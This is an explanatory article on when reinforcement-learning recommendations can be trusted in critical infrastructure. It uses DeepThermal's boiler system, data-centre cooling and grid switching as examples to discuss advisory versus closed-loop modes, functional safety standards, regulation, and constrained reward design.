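# Whether reinforcement-learning recommendations can be trusted for operational decisions in critical infrastructure

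## What a reinforcement-learning recommender does in a plant or control room

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program uses the consequences of actions to learn a rule for choosing what to do next. Engineers have begun to apply it to coal-fired boilers, data-centre cooling and, so far mainly in research, power grids and railways. The trained rule takes in current measurements from a plant and outputs an action, such as a valve position or a target temperature. In many of these systems, the program does not control the equipment directly. It displays the action to an operator, or passes it to an existing control system, to be carried out. A recommender consists of the rule and the software that displays or sends its actions.

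In business computing, this type of software is called prescriptive analytics. *Data-Driven Prescriptive Analytics Applications* (Moesmann and Pedersen, 2024) traces the term to a 2010 IBM paper that divided analytics into three areas. Descriptive analytics covers what happened and why, which at a power station could mean a report on last month's coal use. Predictive analytics covers what will happen, such as tomorrow's demand. Prescriptive analytics finds and suggests the best available decision, such as how far to open an air valve now. Writers usually present the three as a sequence in which each builds on the one before and is worth more to the business. The suggestion may go to a person or directly into an automatic process, and Moesmann and Pedersen find a preference for automation, where possible, in the founding literature.

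Recommendations need a different kind of evidence from forecasts. An analyst can check a demand forecast the next day against actual demand, but can't check a recommendation this way. If the operator opens a valve to 60%, the plant's records show what followed at 60% but can't show what would have followed at 45%. *From Predictive to Prescriptive Analytics* (2014) expresses the difference mathematically. The usual score for a forecast, R², measures how much it improves on predicting the average, relative to a perfect forecast. The score for a prescription is the expected cost of the decision, E[c(z(X); Y)], where X is what the decision-maker observes, z(X) the decision, Y the uncertain outcome and c the cost. As written, the formula suits cases where the decision doesn't affect Y, such as stocking decisions that don't affect customer demand. An analyst can then use old records to calculate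 what any other decision would have cost. A boiler is harder to evaluate because the valve position changes the outcome that the cost depends on.

*Machine Learning Prescriptive Canvas for Optimizing Business Outcomes* (2022) reports that practitioners tend to treat recommendation as a forecasting problem, predicting what people will choose instead of estimating the effect of the recommendation. *Artificial Intelligence for Energy Optimization in Data Centers* (2026) finds a similar gap in cooling research, where studies present a good forecast of server load as a result without measuring the energy it saves. Calling a system "prescriptive" therefore means that it recommends actions, but doesn't establish what evidence would justify following them.

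### States, actions, rewards and policies

A small invented example shows the parts of a reinforcement-learning problem. A server room can be cool, warm or hot, and every ten minutes a controller sets its one fan to slow or fast. The slow setting uses 1 unit of electricity and lets the room get one step warmer (a hot room stays hot). The fast setting uses 3 units and makes the room one step cooler (a cool room stays cool). Every interval that begins with a hot room adds a penalty of 10 units for the risk to the servers. The *state* is the temperature band, the *action* is the fan speed, and the *reward* is minus the sum of the electricity used and any penalty. A *policy* is a rule that gives an action for every state, such as "always slow" or "slow when cool, otherwise fast".

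Over four intervals from a cool start, "always slow" earns −1, −1, −11 and −11, a total of −24. The second policy earns −1, −3, −1 and −3, a total of −8. In any single interval the slow fan earns the better reward because its harm comes later, so training maximises the sum of rewards over time. The number of intervals counted also matters. Over exactly four, the best plan runs the fan slow in the last interval and scores −6, because the resulting hot room is not counted.

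*AI for the Operation of Critical Infrastructures* (Mussi, Losapio and colleagues, 2024), a position paper from a European project on power grids, railways and air traffic, describes the standard formal model of the problem, the Markov decision process. It consists of states S, actions A, a transition function P(s′ | s, a) for the probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, a reward function R(s, a), and a horizon H, the number of steps. The optimal policy maximises the expected total reward, R(s₁, a₁) + … + R(s_H, a_H). For a plant that runs without a natural end, engineers usually drop the horizon and weight later rewards less, using a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. Under the Markov assumption, the next state and the reward depend only on the present state and action, not on earlier history. This assumption is hard to satisfy in real plants because sensors capture only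 part of the true state, a difficulty that Mussi and colleagues describe as ubiquitous in real-world problems.

### How it differs from a forecast and from existing controllers

A forecasting model can learn by comparing its predictions with what happened. *Prospects for Reinforcement Learning* (Lee, Avery and Young, 2023), a guide for energy companies, gives the example of solar power, where forecasts can be corrected against the panels' actual output. In a control problem, nobody knows the right action for each moment, so the algorithm learns only from the reward.

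The best-known case in the field may not have used reinforcement learning. In 2016 Google reported that a neural network's recommendations had cut cooling energy by 40%, a claim later criticized, according to *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* (2026), for its lack of peer review and reproducibility. Lee and colleagues list the cooling work of DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, among the applications of reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count Google's cooling system without a public primary source showing that a reinforcement-learning controller, rather than predictive control, ran it. That caution seems right, so the most-cited success may provide little evidence about reinforcement learning.

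Most plants already run on conventional controllers. The commonest is the PID (proportional-integral-derivative) controller, which holds one measured quantity at a *setpoint*, or target value. It measures the gap between the two and moves a valve or motor according to the size of the gap, its accumulated total and its rate of change. Model predictive control is more ambitious. At each step it uses an explicit model of the plant to predict some distance ahead, searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost, applies the first of them, measures again and repeats. Lee and colleagues compare simple rules and model predictive control with model-free reinforcement learning, the variety whose policy contains no internal model of the plant:

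| | Rule-based control | Model predictive control | Model-free reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model of the plant | None | An accurate one for each system | None in use; a simulator helps in training |
| Main computing effort | Very little | At every decision | In training, before use |
| Guarantee that limits hold | Yes | Yes | No |
| Distance from the best solution | Unknown | Measurable | Unknown |
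| Ease of interpretation | High | Fairly high | Low |

The guarantee in the middle column applies to the model, so the plant can still cross a limit if the model describes it inaccurately. A trained policy produces recommendations quickly and can handle systems that are too difficult to model explicitly, but it has no built-in guarantee, so the assurance has to come from testing and other equipment.

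Researchers disagree about whether replacing conventional control with reinforcement learning is worthwhile. Zhan, Xu and colleagues, who have a product to defend, describe a combustion recommender for coal-fired power stations in *DeepThermal* (2021; conference version 2022). They argue that PID and model predictive control lack the expressive power for a whole boiler and scale badly, so earlier projects had to split the boiler into small sub-systems. Lee and colleagues (2023), who have less at stake, judged that reinforcement learning often did worse than model predictive control, and that the rare comparisons tended to use model predictive control as a straw man. *Digital Twin-Based Cooling System Optimization for Data Center* adds that the literature on data-centre cooling lacks classical gradient-based optimisation, a standard engineering tool. An improvement over a plant's existing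 PID settings therefore does not show that the plant needed reinforcement learning to achieve it.

### Why operators train on recorded data

Reinforcement learning finds good actions by trying bad ones as well. Operators cannot allow this in a power station, where a bad action can damage equipment or interrupt supply. Learning on a real plant is also slow, because a boiler produces data only in real time, whereas a program can play millions of games of Go against itself in simulation.

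One solution is to train the policy in a simulator. Meta's *Simulator-based reinforcement learning for data center cooling optimization* (2024) describes a policy that maps current conditions to an airflow setpoint. Because a policy learning in the live halls might breach service requirements or overheat the equipment, Meta trains it on readings from thousands of sensors and adds simulated conditions that the halls have not yet met. For many plants, though, an accurate simulator isn't feasible. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Zhan, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a later project by DeepThermal's lead author, reports that simulators of server rooms need laborious calibration and still differ greatly from the real rooms.

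Plants have years of stored sensor readings. *Offline* reinforcement learning trains a policy from such records without trying any actions on the real system. Coal plants and data centres use it, as do other industries. *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) describes one team that trained a policy for flatness control in steel-strip rolling from factory data, and another that trained a temperature policy for an industrial distillation column on historical records before fine-tuning it online.

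The records contain only what the *behaviour policy* did, meaning the operators and controllers who ran the plant at the time. Lee and colleagues observe that those controllers are typically conservative. If nobody ever ran the boiler with little excess air at high load, the data hold no evidence about that combination. A learning algorithm will still assign it a value, and if that value is too high, the policy will tend to choose it. This problem is called *distribution shift*, a difference between the states and actions in the training data and those that the policy encounters or chooses in use. Offline methods counter it by keeping the policy near the recorded behaviour, but a policy that only imitates the operators cannot improve on them.

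### Where a recommender sits among the control layers

Industrial control systems are layered, and the layer at which a recommendation enters determines how much other equipment stands between a mistake and the machinery. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), written by the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) with eight partner agencies, describes these layers using the common Purdue model. Level 0 contains the field devices, which are sensors and the actuators that move valves and dampers. Level 1 contains local controllers, each of which regulates a single process automatically. Level 2 contains the local supervisory systems, including the distributed control system (DCS) and the screens operators use to watch and command the process. Level 3 supervises the whole site and includes the historian, the database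 of past readings from which an offline policy learns. Levels 4 and 5 contain business networks. CISA lists recommendations to operators under level 3 and notes that owners may also build them into the local supervisory systems.

A *protection system*, which is separate from this control chain, trips or isolates equipment when a hard limit is reached, regardless of commands from the operator or controllers. A recommender should have no part in that function.

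Many recommenders output setpoints, which conventional controllers then track. If the policy sets a supply-air temperature of 18 °C, a PID controller makes the moment-to-moment adjustments to hold it. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* describes live experiments by Luo and colleagues in 2022, with the equipment company Trane, on the cooling of two commercial buildings. The policy's action was a list of twelve values, some of them temperature or flow setpoints and others on-off switches for equipment. The existing controllers tracked the setpoints. When the policy had no safe action available, control went back to the buildings' ordinary operating sequence, which served as the *fallback*, the conventional controller or manual procedure that takes over from a recommender.

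### One recommendation through DeepThermal

DeepThermal's actions include positions for individual valves and baffles, a lower level of control than a temperature target. It is designed to burn coal more completely. Modern units already convert 90 to 94% of the coal's energy in combustion, but Zhan and colleagues estimate that half a percentage point more would save a 600-megawatt unit over 4,000 tons of coal a year. They report deploying the system in four Chinese coal plants: Nanning, Langfang, Shanxi Xingneng and Xinzhou Guangyu.

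The process has three linked stages. Mills grind the coal to powder. Fans then blow the powder and air into the burner at 20 to 48 points, where the valves must shape a single large fireball. The heat makes steam for the turbine. More than 800 sensors monitor the process, and operators can adjust about 100 quantities. Before training, Zhan and colleagues merged sensors that monitor similar conditions and controls that work in the same way, which left 100 to 170 state values and 30 to 50 actions, depending on the plant. They then resampled one to two years of logs at intervals of 20 to 30 seconds, which gave one to two million records. They left out older logs because equipment wears, so a boiler differs in some respects from what it was five years ago. Using these records and a simulator learned from the same data, they trained a policy with rewards for efficiency and low nitrogen-oxide emissions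 within operating limits.

In daily use, the system's back end converts live sensor data into the same state values as in training. Staff use the overview screen to enter information that has no sensor, notably the chemical properties of the coal. The policy, a fairly small neural network, converts the state into a recommended value for each action. For every control, the screen shows the present value with the recommended value beneath it in red, yellow or blue. Red marks a large deviation of the current setting from the policy's choice and yellow a medium one, and in both cases the operator is meant to adjust the setting. Separate screens cover grinding, burning and the later stages. The designers matched each plant's layout to its existing DCS so that operators could find the corresponding control and make the change themselves. Every few months, the developers can retrain the policy on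 fresh logs.

Two features of this arrangement affect how far anyone should rely on it. First, the colour shows disagreement between the operator and the policy, but not how sure the policy is or how much the change would gain. A red value may therefore mark a real inefficiency or a state with little training data, and colours based on a mistyped coal analysis would look just as certain. Second, the policy is trained on the assumption that the plant receives all 30 to 50 actions together, but a busy operator may carry out only six, which results in a control strategy that neither the operator nor the algorithm chose.

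### Advisory mode, closed-loop mode and the question of trust

DeepThermal, as its developers describe it, works in *advisory mode*, in which the recommender shows its output and an operator decides whether to carry it out. The 2025 data-centre project ran in *closed-loop mode*, in which the actions go to the control system without anyone approving each one. Its policy read about 80 state values every two to five minutes and directly set the fan speed and water valve of each air-cooling unit it controlled, for a total of more than 2,000 hours during 2024. The data centre's operator gave it control of 4 of a room's 11 units at first, then 6, and later all of them.

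CISA similarly distinguishes passive systems, whose recommendations can go through a site's ordinary process for approving changes, from active systems, which influence control directly. It advises owners to limit active control without a human in the loop, since a problem can escalate before operators notice it, and to keep a way to revert to conventional automation or manual operation. Lee and colleagues likewise suggest starting with a person who makes the final decision. However, if operators in advisory mode quietly ignore the worst recommendations, the plant's results will overstate how good the policy is and will be a poor guide to what happens after a move to closed-loop mode.

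Trust is how willing operators and managers are to follow the recommender, while trustworthiness is a property of the system in a given use and can be supported only by evidence about its performance and failures. CISA lists greater trust among the benefits of involving operators in decisions, and separately asks owners to understand the states in which a system fails to give accurate results. Operators may trust a recommender because its layout is familiar and it has worked well for a few weeks, even if nobody has examined it at low load or on unfamiliar coal. They may also ignore a well-tested policy because its reasoning is opaque. Zhan and colleagues write that DeepThermal passed the acceptance checks at its plants and that industry experts thought highly of it. This is a report of trust, and how strongly it supports trustworthiness depends on what the experts checked, which the paper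 does not describe.

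## Deciding which decisions the model may make

A single verdict on a whole recommender is hard to use because it can propose both harmless and dangerous actions. The first task is to separate the decisions it covers and settle how much authority the model may have over each. The model can be excluded from a decision, run on live data without anyone acting on its output (*shadow mode*), advise operators (advisory mode), or act directly (closed-loop mode). An owner might let it set fan speeds directly, have it advise operators on burner air, and exclude it from control of the fuel shut-off valves.

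*Cognito Framework Workbook* (Jones, Stewart and colleagues, 2026), from Idaho National Laboratory, a US government energy laboratory, gives electric utilities a starting point. It sorts uses of AI into four tiers of consequence, following an earlier report from the laboratory, *Adoption of AI in the Utility T&D Sector* (Stewart, Yockey and colleagues, 2025). In the lowest tier, people make the decisions and treat the AI's output as one input among several. In the moderate tier, they have enough time to review an output before anyone acts on it. In the high tier, outputs directly inform critical decisions, such as how to respond to a fault, usually with some time for review. In the highest tier, the AI acts within milliseconds to seconds, too quickly for anyone to check it first.

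These tiers combine how bad an error could be with how long people have to catch it. It is better to rate the two separately, because an error can be disastrous even when people have plenty of time to catch it, or trivial when they have little.

### A procedure for rating decisions

1. List the decisions. For each one, write down what the model would change, how far, how often, and where the action goes. "Optimise combustion" is too vague to rate, whereas "move the upper air valves by up to five percentage points every ten minutes" is specific enough.
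2. Rate the worst consequence. Assume that the action is wrong and takes full effect at a bad moment. Leave likelihood aside for now, since nobody yet has good evidence of how often the policy errs.
3. Rate reversibility. Ask whether undoing the action also undoes its effects, and how long that takes.
4. Estimate the time available. This means the time a person has to check the action beforehand, and the time to correct it afterwards before harm occurs.
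5. Look for independent protection. Equipment counts only if it guards against this particular harm and does not depend on the recommender's sensors, software or network.
6. Assign the highest mode that the ratings allow.

For the second step, Jones and colleagues provide a scoring sheet with nine categories, including injury, equipment damage, length of outage and economic cost, each scored from 0 to 5. The user adds the scores to get a risk level: low up to 15, medium up to 30 and high up to 45. The highest single score is a safer guide than the sum, because adding lets mild scores dilute a severe one. A decision that could kill someone, with a 5 for safety and a 1 in every other category, totals 13 and counts as low risk. The workbook requires its deeper risk analysis only for medium and high totals, so this decision might not receive one.

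The fourth step needs separate estimates of how long an operator can take to consider a recommendation and how long there is to correct a mistake after acting on it, because the two can differ greatly. An operator can spend an hour considering advice on saving coal, since the boiler keeps running on its present settings, but may have only seconds to correct a mistake after moving the valve. Advisory mode depends on the time available to consider the recommendation. If an operator has five seconds to approve an action, the approval adds almost nothing, and the choice is between closed-loop control backed by strong protection and not using the model.

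The model is not used for a decision that is itself a safety function, or for one that could cause severe harm that neither a person nor separate equipment would stop. Advisory mode suits decisions that a person has the time and information to check. Closed-loop mode requires that errors within a fixed range do limited, reversible damage, that independent protection covers errors outside that range, and that a fallback is ready to take over. Shadow mode suits decisions whose ratings are uncertain, and is a sensible first stage for all the others. The assigned mode is the most autonomy a recommender may have, and it reaches that level only after testing.

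### Four decisions rated

The ratings below are illustrative. A particular plant may have less protection, or less time, than is typical.

| Decision | Worst consequence | Reversibility | Time available | Independent protection | Highest mode |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boiler air valves | Furnace explosion | Valve: seconds; shutdown: hours; tube damage: none | Ample before acting, seconds after | Covers loss of flame, not slow damage | Advisory |
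| Data-centre cooling setpoints | Overheated servers and lost service | Usually minutes | Too little to check every action, minutes to correct one | Usually present | Closed-loop, within limits |
| Grid line switching | Spreading blackout, or injury to a repair crew | Not assured | Hours if planned, seconds to minutes in an emergency | Covers equipment more than supply | Advisory if planned, shadow in an emergency |
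| Protection trip | Explosion, fire or death | None | Milliseconds to seconds | None behind it | No use |

Boiler air valves control how much air reaches the flame, and where. Too much air carries heat up the chimney, while too little leaves unburnt fuel and carbon monoxide, which can ignite suddenly elsewhere in the furnace. If the flame becomes unstable, the protection system shuts off the fuel, and restarting a large unit takes hours. The operator still has plenty of time to check a recommendation before following it, which makes DeepThermal's advisory mode a reasonable choice. An owner could later argue for closed-loop control of small valve movements, in a range where the operators have long experience.

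Advisory mode would be a poor safeguard for data-centre cooling. At the 2025 project's interval of two to five minutes, a policy chooses new settings between 288 and 720 times a day. No operator could examine that many properly, so most approvals would become routine. It makes more sense to let the policy act directly within a temperature range that leaves time for conventional cooling to bring the room back under control. Servers commonly slow down or switch themselves off when they overheat, which limits damage to equipment but doesn't protect the service. Densely packed rooms heat up faster than sparse ones, so each room needs its own estimate of the time available.

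Line switching shows why the decision has to be defined narrowly. Opening a transmission line moves its power onto other lines, which may then overload and disconnect. Jones and colleagues place switching in three tiers. Software that plans switching for maintenance is in the low tier, because people review the plan at length before carrying it out. Software that calculates switching sequences during an outage is in the high tier, because an error could damage equipment or endanger crews. Autonomous rerouting of power is in the highest tier.

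Opening a line is hard to reverse, because the voltages at its two ends may then drift too far out of step for operators to reconnect it safely. Protective relays don't solve this problem, because they save an overloaded line by disconnecting it, which can spread the overload to neighbouring lines. Cuthrell (2026), in *NERC Warns AI Data Centers Threaten Grid Reliability*, reports cases in which more than 1,000 megawatts of computing load dropped off the North American grid within seconds, potentially faster than conventional operators can respond.

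In its 2025 white paper *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning*, ERCOT, which runs most of the Texas grid, recommends machine learning as decision support to help operators decide faster during critical moments. But operators have the least time to catch bad advice in those moments. Planned switching is a much better place to start, because engineers can first run their usual power-flow study on the model's proposal.

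A protection trip is the simplest of the four to decide, because it is the last layer and no other equipment catches its mistakes. Jones and colleagues put autonomous control of grid protection in their highest tier and class it as "Future State", meaning it has no significant operational deployments. A conventional trip compares a measurement with a fixed limit, and engineers can test it by simulating the measurement. A learned policy would give up that testability for very little benefit. Software that only monitors the protection equipment for wear makes a different decision, so an owner should rate it separately.

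### Functional safety and integrity levels

The engineering discipline behind the fifth step is *functional safety*. It concerns the part of a plant's safety that depends on protective systems working correctly. A *safety function* is a specific job that one of these systems performs, such as closing the fuel valves when the flame goes out. The main international standard, IEC 61508, grades safety functions by safety integrity level, or SIL, from 1 to 4. Engineers choose the level according to how much risk the function has to remove, and each level has a target band for dangerous failures:

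| Level | Function needed no more than once a year: probability that it fails when needed | Function needed more often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 | 10⁻⁶ to 10⁻⁵ |
| SIL 2 | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100 | 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁶ |
| SIL 3 | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 | 10⁻⁸ to 10⁻⁷ |
| SIL 4 | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁸ |

Engineers can estimate how fast hardware wears out, but software fails because of design mistakes, which recur whenever the same conditions do. IEC 61508 therefore adds to its numerical targets a set of requirements for how developers specify, write and check software, and these become stricter at higher levels.

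A recommender that performs no safety function needs no SIL. The standard lets an owner treat a plant's ordinary control system the same way, but the owner may not then claim a dangerous failure rate below 10⁻⁵ per hour, or about one failure in eleven years. An owner should be at least as cautious about a closed-loop recommender.

A good operating record won't quickly establish even that rate. Suppose the closed-loop cooling project had no dangerous failures in its 2,000 hours. A standard statistical rule divides three by the number of failure-free hours to give an upper limit with 95% confidence, which here is 1.5 × 10⁻³ per hour. That limit is 150 times the rate an owner may assume for an ordinary control system, so the owner has to base the safety argument on the protection behind the policy.

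### How an efficiency recommender can create a hazard

A model that only saves fuel can still affect safety, because the most economical settings often lie close to a limit. Cutting excess air saves coal, but cutting too much leaves the flame short of oxygen. Raising a server room's temperature saves electricity but shortens the time between a fan failure and overheating. A policy rewarded for efficiency will tend to use up these safety margins unless its objective or its limits prevent this.

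The effect on risk can be calculated roughly. Suppose a boiler has a SIL 2 flame-protection function with a 1 in 200 chance of failing when needed. Under manual operation, the flame becomes dangerously unstable once in ten years, so the protection fails to stop an accident about once in 2,000 years. If the policy runs the boiler closer to its limits and the flame becomes unstable every year, the protection fails to stop an accident about once in 200 years. The risk is ten times higher even though the protection equipment is as reliable as before. At more than one demand a year, the function also moves to the right-hand column of the table, and engineers have to reassess it on a different basis.

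ISO/IEC TR 5469, the international technical report on AI and functional safety, covers this situation under Usage Level C, its category for AI that is not part of a safety function but can affect one indirectly. The Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) reproduces the report's text unchanged. The report's example is an AI technique that raises or lowers the demand rate on a safety system. A policy that keeps a flame steadier than the operators did would lower that rate and make the plant safer.

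Other hazards don't trigger the protection system. Too little air near the furnace walls speeds up corrosion of the steel tubes, which can continue for months without crossing a trip limit. A faulty oxygen sensor could mislead both the policy and the operator, since they rely on the same reading. If the protection system also uses that sensor, it isn't independent for the purposes of the fifth step.

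### Machine learning in the safety standards

TR 5469 classifies uses of AI by two criteria, the first of which is the AI's role. Level A covers AI inside a safety-related system while it operates, and Level B covers AI used only to develop one. Level C covers the indirect influence just described. Level D applies when separation and control of the AI's behaviour ensure that it has no effect on the safety function.

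The second line is how well existing engineering methods can handle the technology. Developers can build and review Class I technology entirely under existing functional-safety standards. Class II needs additional methods, such as extra verification, to reduce risk enough. For Class III, no known methods were sufficient when the report came out. The report places deep-learning models more likely in Class II or III, although the ordinary code libraries they run on may qualify as Class I.

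On this scheme, DeepThermal is probably a Level C use of Class II or III technology. The class matters because, at Levels A to C, the report identifies a workable set of requirements for Class II but none for Class III. These levels also rule out a policy that keeps learning while it runs. An owner could try to reach Level D, where existing risk-reduction methods apply whatever the class. That would be hard for burner air, because the policy affects the flame that the protection system monitors. It is more realistic for cooling, where fixed temperature limits and a separate backup can contain the policy's effects.

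TR 5469 is a technical report that provides information and an example classification, so meeting it is not certification. It also says that mature functional-safety standards do not cover AI and that some explicitly forbid it.

IEC 61508 is less absolute. According to *Functional Safety and Artificial Intelligence*, a blog post from the chip maker Analog Devices, the software part of the standard lists AI as "not recommended" above SIL 1 and makes no recommendation for or against it at SIL 1. A developer may still use AI above SIL 1, but has to justify the choice and agree it with the assessor. The entry in the 2010 edition specifically concerns AI for fault correction, rather than for controlling a process such as combustion. The entry is good evidence that a learned policy should not perform a SIL 2 trip, but it has little bearing on a policy that suggests valve positions to an operator.

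A 2026 draft amendment to the European software standard for railways, *Railway Applications*, makes a similar distinction. It would state that machine learning has potential uses in areas that are not safety-critical, and give examples.

### Guidance from agencies and regulators

The joint guidance that CISA and its partner agencies issued in December 2025 is voluntary. It covers reinforcement learning as a machine-learning technique. Besides the limit on active control already mentioned, the agencies ask owners to consider first whether an established technology would do the job. They also recommend setting thresholds at which a plant returns to non-AI control, and updating existing safety procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail.

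In the guidance's strongest warning, the agencies write that AI such as language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" in industrial control, because AI can hallucinate, or produce plausible but false information. A boiler policy can't invent facts because it only outputs valve positions. However, it can output a position that looks reliable in a state its training didn't cover, which gives an operator much the same problem. The same passage adds a milder warning that also applies to reinforcement learning, that AI may not be reliable enough to make critical decisions independently in industrial settings. The guidance doesn't prohibit reinforcement learning, but it doesn't support using a policy in a safety function either.

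NERC, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid. Among other things, these require grid control rooms to employ certified human operators. In November 2024 NERC published a white paper on AI and machine learning in real-time system operations, but its white papers are not enforceable. Its newer work is mostly about large electricity users. The *Large Loads Reliability Guideline*, from Texas RE, the regional body for Texas, describes non-binding advice and a top-level alert on these users, with mandatory standards due for filing by the end of 2026. These documents treat AI data centres as a source of sudden changes in demand and do not settle what an AI system may decide in a control room.

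Nuclear regulators also consider consequence and autonomy together. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission's 2023 strategic plan for AI describes a scale of uses, from machines that give a person information to machines that decide without human intervention. The Commission expects to apply more scrutiny as autonomy increases. A 2024 paper of principles, issued jointly with the Canadian and British regulators, relates the necessary care to both the consequences of a failure and the degree of autonomy. Under this approach, a system that advises on turbine efficiency would face very different demands from one that controls reactor cooling, even if both used the same algorithm.

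The European Union's Artificial Intelligence Act lists AI as high-risk if it is intended as a *safety component* in the management and operation of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. As adopted in 2024, the Act defines a safety component as one that performs a safety function, or whose failure endangers people's health and safety or property. The accompanying explanation refers to systems that directly protect infrastructure or people but that the infrastructure doesn't need in order to run, such as water-pressure monitoring and fire-alarm controls in cloud-computing centres.

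An efficiency recommender in advisory mode probably falls outside this definition. It performs no safety function, and its failure should only waste fuel if the operator and the protection system work as they should. That argument is weaker if the policy controls burner valves directly, because a malfunction might then endanger property or people, and the second half of the definition has no exception for software meant to save money. The owner's own ratings are useful evidence. If the fifth step finds no independent protection against a serious harm, the owner will find it difficult to argue that a failure of the recommender endangers nobody.

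High-risk status brings duties that include risk management, record-keeping and human oversight. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending law that took effect on 27 July 2026 moved the date to 2 December 2027 for these infrastructure uses and to 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products, according to *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* in The National Law Review (2026). A recommender that owners choose now will probably be in service when the duties begin.

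### How strict the limits should be

The case for strict limits is that rare, large losses could outweigh small, steady gains. DeepThermal's developers estimate that it saves over 4,000 tons of coal a year. A 600-megawatt unit burns about 4,300 tons a day at full output, assuming 0.3 kilograms per kilowatt-hour, so the yearly saving is roughly one day's fuel, and a few extra days of forced outage could cancel it. An explosion would cost far more than the policy could save over the life of the plant. The technology also adds complexity, which CISA lists as a risk in itself because it makes faults harder to trace.

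Existing practice also has risks and waste. Jones and colleagues include an optional set of questions about what happens if a utility does *not* adopt the AI, such as whether present problems will get worse. These questions would be better made compulsory, because a review that covers only the dangers of change will nearly always favour the present arrangement. A coal plant that rejects a sound recommender keeps burning more coal than it needs to. It may also miss a safety benefit, if the policy would have kept the boiler steadier and triggered the protection system less often.

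Limits can also be counterproductive. Requiring approval for hundreds of cooling adjustments a day would take up operators' attention with minor decisions. In a boiler, an approval requirement also lets operators carry out only part of a recommended set of actions. In such cases, limiting how much each action can change a setting may be a better safeguard than requiring approval, and the owner can widen the range as evidence accumulates.

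The disagreement matters much less at the top of the scale. Nearly all the savings that developers report come from routine adjustments to air, fuel and cooling, so an owner who keeps learned policies out of protection trips gives up almost none of them. The hard cases are closed-loop control of a boiler and emergency switching on a grid, where the possible benefits and harm are both substantial. In these cases, whoever wants to let the model make more decisions should bear the burden of proof and present a *safety case*, a structured argument with evidence that the system is acceptably safe for that particular use.

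## Setting the objective and the operating limits

Once an owner has decided which settings a recommender may change, someone has to define a good result in numbers. A boiler operator tries to burn little coal, meet the grid's demand, stay within the emissions permit and avoid wearing out the equipment. Each of these goals has to become either part of the reward or a numerical limit that the policy may not break to earn more reward. A goal left out of both affects the policy only by accident, for example because offline training keeps the policy close to what careful operators did.

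### Turning plant goals into a reward

DeepThermal's reward at each step is r = 0.8 × Effi + 0.2 × Emi, where Effi is combustion efficiency and Emi is the reduction in nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions. Zhan and colleagues chose 0.8 because efficiency is the primary concern of many power plants. With these weights, the reward increases whenever the policy gives up fewer than four units of NOx reduction for one extra unit of efficiency.

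The effect of weighting efficiency at 0.8 and NOx at 0.2 depends on the units. In one test at the Langfang plant, efficiency rose by 0.65 percentage points and NOx fell by about 10 milligrams per cubic metre. If the reward used those units directly, NOx would contribute 2.0 to the improvement and efficiency 0.52. If the designers instead divided each quantity by a typical range, say 4 percentage points for efficiency and 100 milligrams per cubic metre for NOx, efficiency would contribute 0.13 and NOx only 0.02. The paper doesn't give its scaling, so the 0.8 doesn't show how strongly the policy favours saving coal over cleaner exhaust. An owner should ask how much extra NOx would cancel out a gain of a tenth of a percentage point in efficiency when the reward is calculated.

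Grid researchers disagree about what to reward. *Optimizing Power Grid Topologies with Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a survey, finds that many rewards measure spare capacity on transmission lines, while another measures energy losses. Some authors don't document their reward. *Robust Defense Against Extreme Grid Events Using Dual-Policy Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) describes a policy whose designers tried several rewards, then prioritized how long the grid survives over economic efficiency. Two grid-control policies may therefore be trained for quite different goals.

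### The constrained Markov decision process

Some goals shouldn't have an exchange rate. A plant can't make up for dangerous furnace pressure by saving coal. The *constrained Markov decision process* handles such goals by adding limits to the ordinary model of states and actions. It consists of:

- states S, actions A and transition probabilities P(s′ | s, a), as before;
- a reward function r(s, a) and a discount factor γ;
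- cost functions c₁, …, c_m, each of which is positive when the plant breaks a particular limit and usually zero otherwise;
- thresholds d₁, …, d_m, one for each cost.

For a policy π, the expected total reward is R(π) = E[Σ γᵗ r(s_t, a_t)], and the expected total of cost i is C_i(π) = E[Σ γᵗ c_i(s_t, a_t)]. Both sums run over all future steps t. The problem is to maximise R(π) subject to C_i(π) ≤ d_i for every i from 1 to m.

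*A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) sets out this general form, with a threshold for each cost. DeepThermal uses a simpler form. Its costs include failures to keep load, internal pressure and temperature within requirements. Zhan and colleagues combine them into one weighted cost, c̃ = α₁c₁ + … + α_m c_m, with weights based on expert opinion, and require only that its expected discounted total stay below a single threshold l. They don't publish the weights or the value of l.

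### How a Lagrange multiplier enforces a limit

Most training algorithms improve a policy by adjusting it towards a higher score, and the limit has to enter that score somehow. The usual method turns it into a price. The score becomes

L(π, λ) = R(π) − λ(C(π) − l),

where the *Lagrange multiplier* λ, which is never negative, is the price of one unit of cost. Training alternates between two steps. It first holds λ fixed and adjusts the policy to raise L. It then holds the policy fixed and updates the price:

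λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(π) − l)),

where η sets the size of the step. The price rises while the policy's cost is above the limit and falls while it is below.

The invented server room from the first section illustrates the process if a limit replaces its penalty for a hot room, so that the room may be hot in at most 10% of intervals. Over a long run, "always slow" uses 1 unit of electricity per interval and leaves the room permanently hot. "Slow when cool, otherwise fast" uses an average of 2 units and never lets the room get hot. Training starts with λ = 0 and produces "always slow". If η is 0.5, λ then rises by 0.45 a round, to 0.45, 0.90 and 1.35. Once λ passes 1, the heat outweighs the unit of electricity saved, and training switches to "slow when cool, otherwise fast". λ then falls by 0.05 a round until it drops below 1 and training switches back to "always slow".

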